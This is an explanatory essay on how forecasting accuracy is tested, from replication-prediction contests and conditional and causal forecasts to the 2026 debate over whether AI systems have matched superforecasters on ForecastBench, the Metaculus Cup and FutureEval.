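The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, ran a public contest of this kind, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received the results of hundreds of earlier replications as training data, along with a set of new claims. Each claim came with details of the article, the reported result and, where available, the effect size and p-value. Teams had to give the probability that each claim would hold up in new data.

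In the first round, ten teams submitted 30 sets of predictions for 132 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Every team beat random numbers, but none beat a constant forecast of 50%, which always has a Brier score of 0.25. The organisers released the outcomes as training data for the second round, in which every team's best entry beat that score. The Center for Open Science reports that only 8 of 15 teams did so in the third round.

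| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best entry beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top fifth compared with bottom fifth of predictions | 4 points higher | 78% against 33% | 61% against 29% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers' preprint on the first two rounds, also reports the chance that a model would rank a claim that replicated above one that did not. The median rose from 53% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a workable way to assess research.

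The third round is hard to interpret because it had only 41 claims. Suppose a team knows nothing and gives each claim either 35% or 65% at random. It would beat 0.25 about 17% of the time with 41 claims, but only 5% of the time with 130. If it could submit three independent sets and count the best, as teams could in the first round, its chance in the third round would be about 44%.

The third round also drew its claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and fewer of them replicated. The organisers suggest that predictions were too high because the teams had learned from rounds with higher replication rates. This can't be the whole explanation, because raising otherwise calibrated forecasts by 9 points worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.09², or about 0.008.

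A good score at predicting replications would not show how a system made its predictions. It might have assessed each study's design, or it might have relied on the p-value, since weak results are less likely to replicate. A simple formula using only the p-value would be a harder baseline to beat than a constant forecast of 50%.

### Which outcome the algorithm predicts

Coston's statistical test addresses a similar doubt about algorithms that seem to predict one thing but actually predict another. For example, St George's Medical School in London once used an algorithm trained on its past admissions decisions, and the algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities.

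The test borrows the idea of a placebo. If patients improve as much on a dummy pill as on the real one, the drug probably isn't what helped them. Similarly, if an admissions algorithm predicts an applicant's gender as well as it predicts success on the course, it may not be measuring academic promise. The test works as follows:

1. The tester names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as later grades or employment, and one that the algorithm must not be predicting, such as gender.
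2. The tester recalibrates the algorithm's output separately for each outcome, since numbers scaled to predict grades would otherwise fit gender badly for no interesting reason.
3. The tester compares the average errors. The algorithm passes only if its error is significantly larger for the forbidden outcome than for every acceptable one.

The algorithm's predictions can correlate with the forbidden outcome, because gender may be correlated with real success, but the algorithm must predict the acceptable outcomes better than the forbidden one. In Coston's admissions example, the algorithm passed this test for gender but not for race.

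Failing the test does not prove that the algorithm was predicting race. The burden of proof is on the algorithm, so even a sound one can fail if there are too few data. An algorithm that passes for gender may still be unable to recognise good students. Coston recommends that developers who can't get their algorithm to pass reconsider its data and purpose, instead of adjusting it until the numbers look better.

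A tester could use the same comparison in the replication contest. If a system's scores predicted the journal's fame better than they predicted whether the claim replicated, its users would have reason to doubt that it was judging the evidence.

### Stating when a model should no longer be trusted

An algorithm may also rely on a pattern that holds now but will disappear. In *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, Xue (2026) proposes that before developers test a model for data such as prices and demand, they should state the conditions that would invalidate it.

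His main real example is the price of electricity in Germany from 2012 to 2017. In the early years, a model could do well by assuming that the price would be close to what it was 24 hours earlier. Wind and solar power then grew quickly, and the correlation between prices a day apart fell from 0.70 to 0.51. The price's correlation with demand minus wind and solar output was much more stable, staying between 0.76 and 0.81.

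Xue trained 96 versions of standard models on the early data and chose the one with the lowest error on a validation period. Its error on a standardised scale rose from 0.284 in that period to 0.399 after renewable power grew. Testing more versions lowered the chosen model's error on past data but did not make it more reliable later.

One part of his own model uses the stable relationship, and the other adds a correction learned from recent patterns. Before testing, he sets a limit on how unusual the inputs can be so that 95% of the training inputs fall within it. When new inputs exceed the limit, the model reduces the correction and relies on the stable relationship. Its error after the change was about 0.18. On an artificial benchmark, the same two-part model had a larger error when the correction stayed on throughout.

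The condition can trigger before any forecast has failed, because it depends only on the inputs. But it can't detect a change that leaves the inputs looking normal, such as a new rule for setting prices. It also tests only the learned correction, not the relationship assumed to be stable. Xue designed the model years after the German market had changed, so he could know which relationship would last. A stronger test would apply the method to a market whose next change is still unknown.

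### Near-term questions as a stand-in

Long-range forecasters can state similar conditions, for example that their view of 2050 would be wrong if something failed to happen by 2030. A tester can then check the nearer prediction. This works only if the near and distant events are connected. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say that good proxies for such distant outcomes are elusive.

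Suppose one forecaster expects a disaster by 2100 and another doesn't. If both give an event in 2030 a 30% chance, its outcome can't favour either view. If the worried forecaster gives it 60% and the other gives it 20%, and it happens, the odds that the worried forecaster is right should triple, assuming each 2030 forecast follows from the forecaster's view of 2100.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how hard it is to find such questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including artificial intelligence, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had done extremely well in earlier forecasting contests. The two groups agreed on many short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the long-run risks.

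Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat the two simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend.

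Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These results favour the experts, but rapid progress in AI affected all four, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Both groups overestimated how fast clean hydrogen and carbon capture would advance.

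The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest. Nobody can yet use the short-run scores to decide whose long-run estimates to believe. The two kinds of skill could still be related, since a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which would weaken any correlation that exists. Agreement among participants about long-run risks would not show that their estimates are accurate, and their accuracy will remain unknown for decades.

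The next group of questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has also published work on "conditional trees", a way of finding near-term questions whose answers would help people forecast a distant one.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if a certain party wins an election. If the party loses, nobody can score the forecast. When conditions are met only 10% of the time, a tester needs 1,000 conditional questions to get 100 that can be scored.

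A forecast can also influence whether its own condition is met. Suppose a system tells a city that its chance of flooding is 5% if it builds a barrier and 60% if it doesn't. The city builds the barrier, so nobody finds out whether the 60% was right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts that are correct for the conditions that can occur after the forecast from those that are also correct for the conditions that can't.

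Consistency checks can partly test a conditional forecast whose condition is never met. If a system gives a recession a 50% chance overall and each of two candidates a 50% chance of winning an election, its forecasts of a recession under each winner must average 50%. Forecasts of 80% and 20% pass this check, but so do 50% and 50%, which imply that the chance of a recession is the same whoever wins.

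Good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. In 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested this about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new benchmark.

### Causal forecasts

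Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question a user has in mind. Someone who asks how the economy will do if the Democrats win usually wants to know whether the victory would affect the economy. Astral Codex Ten points out that causation may run the other way, because a bad economy under a Republican president can help the Democrats win.

Suppose that only the state of the economy before the election matters, and that it stays the same whoever wins. The table shows the chances of each combination.

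| | Democrats win | Republicans win |
|---|---|---|
| Economy already bad | 40% | 10% |
| Economy already good | 10% | 40% |

The correct conditional forecast of a bad economy is 80% if the Democrats win and 20% if the Republicans win. A forecaster who gives these numbers gets the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule, even though the election has no effect on the economy.

The difference disappears if the system makes separate forecasts for a good and a bad economy before the election. One proposal is to do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which would be impractical for people but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out a factor that influences both the election and the economy.

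Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying to test causal forecasts using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can save a game, change one decision, and replay it many times from the same point. The replays show the range of outcomes with and without the change, so the researchers can score ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts about the same world. Because the game is simpler than real politics, a system that separates cause from correlation in Freeciv may still fail to do so in an election, but failing in the game would be good reason to distrust its causal forecasts elsewhere.

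*What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) proposes measuring whether a forecast of data such as sales or traffic fits both the past figures and an imagined event described in words. This can expose a forecast that leaves out the event, but it can't show that the predicted effect is the right size.

Experiments can provide real outcomes for testing causal claims, because the researcher decides who receives the treatment. One claim in the first replication round was that people feel more pressed for time as a result of noticing more conflict between their goals. A tester can hide the result of a new experiment on such a claim and score the forecasts when the result is published, but such experiments are rarely possible for elections, wars or national laws.

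## Have AI systems matched the best human forecasters?

On the tests available at the end of 2026, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters score too closely to tell which are more accurate. The popular claim is stronger. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and a contest called the Metaculus Cup as examples.

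The ForecastBench claim comes from *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2026. The table presents the paper's comparison as a harness.

| Part | In the July 2026 comparison |
|---|---|
| Claim | Several AI systems are as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench |
| System | Entries from AI developers, which may use search, extra training or several models |
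| Questions | 500 yes/no questions every two weeks |
| Hidden outcomes | Events that have not happened when the systems forecast |
| Score | The Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions |
| Reference forecast | The superforecasters' median forecasts from July 2024 |
| Pass rule | No margin stated; the institute reports whether it can reject equal accuracy |

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results appear to be public as of early December, so the comparison still uses human forecasts from 2024.

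### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Half of ForecastBench's questions are dataset questions, which software generates from databases. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its average for the previous year. The other half are market questions from four forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

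For market questions, entrants in the main tournament also see the platform's forecast, usually a price. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explains that this price is typically ten days old when the entrants' forecasts are due. The superforecasters also saw a price.

Because the AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecast's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so lower scores are better. If the market gave 60% to an event that happened, its squared error was 0.16. A system that gave 70% had a squared error of 0.09 and an adjusted score of −0.07.

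Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of forecasters who answered overlapping sets of questions. Suppose an older model averaged 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.19 on the 2025 questions. If its ability stayed the same, the 2025 questions were harder by 0.04, and a new model that scores 0.16 on them would probably have scored about 0.12 on the 2024 questions. The institute's statistical model makes this adjustment for all forecasters and questions at once.

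The estimate goes wrong if the older model's forecasts get worse as its knowledge ages. Later questions then look harder than they are, and new models get too much credit. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous recalculation of the benchmark's market scores, reports that the institute excludes models from the estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

The institute also waits 50 days before it adds a new entry to the main leaderboard, because early scores are unstable. Dominus reports, from the institute's analysis, that even after 50 days only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there. A separate preliminary leaderboard gives results after about ten days, but only for dataset questions.

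### The July 2026 result

In autumn 2025, the best AI model on the tournament leaderboard was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

By spring 2026 the projected date had moved to March 2027, or to May 2027 if the Forecasting Research Institute drew the line on its new scale, the Brier Index, instead of the Brier score. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Both projections used the same forecasts and outcomes, so the two-month difference shows how rough such projections are.

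The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, well before either date. The top AI system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several language models forecast. Another model then examines their reasoning and gives the final probability.

The institute compared this system and three others with the superforecasters and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy for any of the four.

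| Developer of the system | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. These results aren't fully independent, because the top three entries came from one company, Torchcast, and all 17 answered the same kinds of dataset question.

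The institute warned that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the intervals overlap substantially. It said the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Why a high p-value does not establish equality

A one-sided p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the tested direction, 41% of the time. This result gives no reason to reject equal accuracy, but a small test seldom would, even if the two differed. With ten questions, for example, a good forecaster and a mediocre one would usually be "statistically indistinguishable".

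The market questions show how much room is left for a real difference. Dominus calculated how far each forecaster beat the market price, after the subtraction described above:

| Forecaster | Lead over the market | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 |

On the market questions, Cassi's system is ahead of the superforecasters by 0.0047. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that lead runs from 0.020 behind to 0.029 ahead. These results are therefore consistent with a human advantage about as large as the overall gap between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in 2025, and also with a clear AI advantage.

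Much of this uncertainty comes from the human sample. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, which gives their score a margin of error of about ±0.017. Testing the AI systems on thousands more questions would not reduce that part of the uncertainty.

To establish parity, the tester needs an equivalence test, which assumes a meaningful difference unless the evidence rules it out. The plan would state the largest difference that still counts as parity, such as 0.01, and the claim would pass only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lay within that margin.

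Two equally good forecasters answering the same questions would need about 440 independent questions for an 80% chance of passing, if their scores differed from question to question as little as those of the strong AI systems on BTF-3. The real number is likely higher, because people and AI systems probably differ more than two AI systems do.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the claim eight days after the institute published it. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points are sound.

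The main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters who made them also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the company's own forecasters discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 in a basic client project.

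This objection mainly narrows the claim. AI systems may well have matched the median of individual superforecasters working under the conditions of 2024. That wouldn't show that they have matched a team of superforecasters with time to talk, which ForecastBench has never tested.

The company also criticises the questions. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, depend on records that a system can look up, much as dataset questions do. AI developers now know the templates for dataset questions and can tune their systems to them, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time. This is a good reason to give the AI systems' lead on dataset questions less weight. It should be possible to test whether developers have done this, because their systems should then lose some of that lead when the institute changes the templates.

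Early leads on dataset questions have also faded before. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. A month later, after more questions had resolved, only one did.

Good Judgment's third complaint is that AI systems may be repeating market prices. The evidence is Bastani and colleagues' finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying the crowd also made a system look accurate in the conference version of ForecastBench (2025), because the team scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the crowd's current forecast.

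Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. An AI system did about as well as the market, but according to its written reasons, it had relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market gave it a chance in the low 90s. But when the event happens, a forecast of 100% has a Brier score only 0.0064 better than a forecast of 92%, and the company chose the example after the outcome was known.

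The institute had already conceded in July that its comparison with 2024 was an extrapolation. Besides the new superforecaster round, it planned new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. Good Judgment replied that the results of another round like the last would also go out of date, and that it would prefer a continuing public contest in which forecasters can update their forecasts and decision-makers suggest the questions. A single new round would still be a large improvement if the AI systems and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time, because the comparison would no longer depend on the difficulty adjustment.

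### What copying the price would score

Dominus examined the copying problem by working out what a forecaster would score by submitting the displayed price unchanged. The calculation follows the benchmark's own scoring:

1. Take the forecaster's average Brier score on market questions and subtract the market's average on the same questions. For the superforecasters, this is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.
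2. Add the market's average Brier score across the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The superforecasters now have 0.0596.
3. Convert the result to the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √score). The superforecasters get 75.6.

Submitting the market price from the due date would give an adjusted score of zero, and so an index of 72.3. The displayed price was older and slightly less accurate, by 0.0076, so copying it would give an index of 70.9.

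| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Displayed price, copied | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

The bottom two rows are medians. Without the price, the models did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 50. When they were given the price, they did worse than if they had simply copied it as their forecast.

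Copying the displayed price therefore can't explain the position of Cassi's system, which scored 5.7 points above that level. The system may have added information, been lucky, or found a better price elsewhere, for example by using a real-money market's price to answer a Manifold question.

Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better.

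The method largely matches the institute's documentation. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the difficulty of a market question is the market's Brier score, and that tournament entrants see the market price, which is usually ten days old. The arithmetic also reproduces the published index, but two of Dominus's conclusions are too strong.

The test compared entries with the price on the due date, although the headline result is that 442 entries scored worse than the price they were shown. The due-date price was more recent and harder to beat. On the published leaderboard, 35 of 273 entries fall between the two prices, so some entries that lost to the due-date price may have beaten the displayed one. Dominus says no participant saw the due-date price, but Bastani and colleagues had already pointed out that models could look up current prices before submitting. The due-date price is the fairer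 reference for a system with a search tool, and the institute gave Dominus this reason for using it.

Dominus also argues that the results for Cassi's system and the superforecasters need no correction for multiple comparisons, because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's reference since 2024. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was ahead on this same leaderboard, largely on the same questions. If 90 independent entries had no advantage over the market, the best of them would reach a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time. The system needs a test on new questions before anyone can say it beats the market.

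Dominus found some support for comparing scores from different question sets. Forecasters do better against the market when its price is near 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions could make the forecasters who answered it look more skilled than they are. Adjusting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. But the adjustment can't show whether markets were harder to beat in 2026 than in 2024.

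### An index that moves when the forecasts do not

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though they had made no new forecasts. The market's average error rose by 37% as harder questions entered the pool, and step 2 of the calculation adds that average to everyone's score.

The drift affects how large a gap looks. In April, Good Judgment noted that the best AI system scored 75.8 against the superforecasters' 80.3, and calculated that the AI's error was about 50% larger. Those scores differ by 0.020 on the Brier scale. With the August average, the same difference would make the AI's error only about a third larger.

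This problem doesn't affect comparisons on a single date, because every forecaster's score gets the same addition. The adjusted score from step 1, which Dominus recommends, is better for following a forecaster over time.

Another weakness of the index is that, for a single question, it amounts to the linear score, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. After a reader pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the index is not guaranteed to be proper, but said the ranking is unaffected.

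### A system that reports beating the crowd

Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) seems to contradict Dominus. Murphy built a search agent that keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each step. He backtested it on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. The baseline was the market price for market questions and a base rate for dataset questions.

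| Questions | Agent's lead over the baseline, in index points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 2.3 | No |
| Dataset | 4.5 | Yes |
| Overall | 3.4 | Yes |

The overall lead is significant mainly because of the dataset questions, where the agent only had to beat a base rate. On market questions, the agent was 0.1 points behind the market price in the October round and 5.1 points ahead in the November round, and neither difference was significant. These results are compatible with Dominus's finding that no AI system has clearly beaten the market on these questions.

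The backtest may also have favored the agent. An audit found later information in 1.5% of the retained search results, which could improve the agent's score but not the baseline's. Kevin Murphy says the evaluation does not establish how well the agent would forecast live. His index values also can't be compared with the leaderboard's, because the market price alone scored 81.5 on his questions.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint that Vaticinus Research published on its own website, is more pessimistic. It uses 25 rounds of ForecastBench and concludes that leading language models add almost no information to a market price, while the superforecasters add at least ten times as much. The superforecaster result again comes from the single round in 2024. The conclusion about language models may not apply to specialised systems such as Cassi's,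 which combine several language models with search.

### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems have also competed directly with people. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems took second and fifth place.

A bot called laertes won, and the London company Mantic came second. Mantic's chief executive gave examples of its forecasts in CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). Early in the contest, Mantic's system gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance, when the consensus was roughly 30%. Its Brier score for that forecast was 0.36, compared with 0.49 for the consensus (lower is better). This is a real advantage on one question,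 but a company can usually find a few such successes after any contest.

The order near the top changed considerably in the last two weeks. The August standings in the table are from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

| Place | 20 August | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (AI) | laertes (AI) |
| 2 | Human | Mantic (AI) |
| 3 | Human | Human |
| 4 | Cassi (AI) | Human |
| 5 | Mantic (AI) | FutureSearch (AI) |

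Cassi's system, which was central to the ForecastBench dispute, dropped out of the top five. Rankings also change between contests. Preseen, an AI forecasting company that de Neufville works with, came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer.

The result shows that an AI system can finish ahead of every person in a large open contest. It is weaker evidence about average ability, because of the winner's curse and the advantage that bold forecasts can have in contests. How much three places in the top five mean also depends on how many entrants were AI systems. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, and this contest doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

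Some developers point to their trading profits instead. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These profits suggest that the traders found mispriced bets. But traders can choose which questions to bet on, and the second result, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, is an extreme case chosen from a very large number of accounts.

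The Pros and bots in Metaculus's FutureEval tournament answer the same questions, which makes it a better comparison than either ForecastBench or the Cup. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten Pros led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros had led by 20 points. The p-value implies a 95% margin of roughly ±6 points, so the bots have closed most of that gap. But either side could have a real lead of up to about 6 points, which is equivalent to giving 70% instead of 66% to every event that happens.
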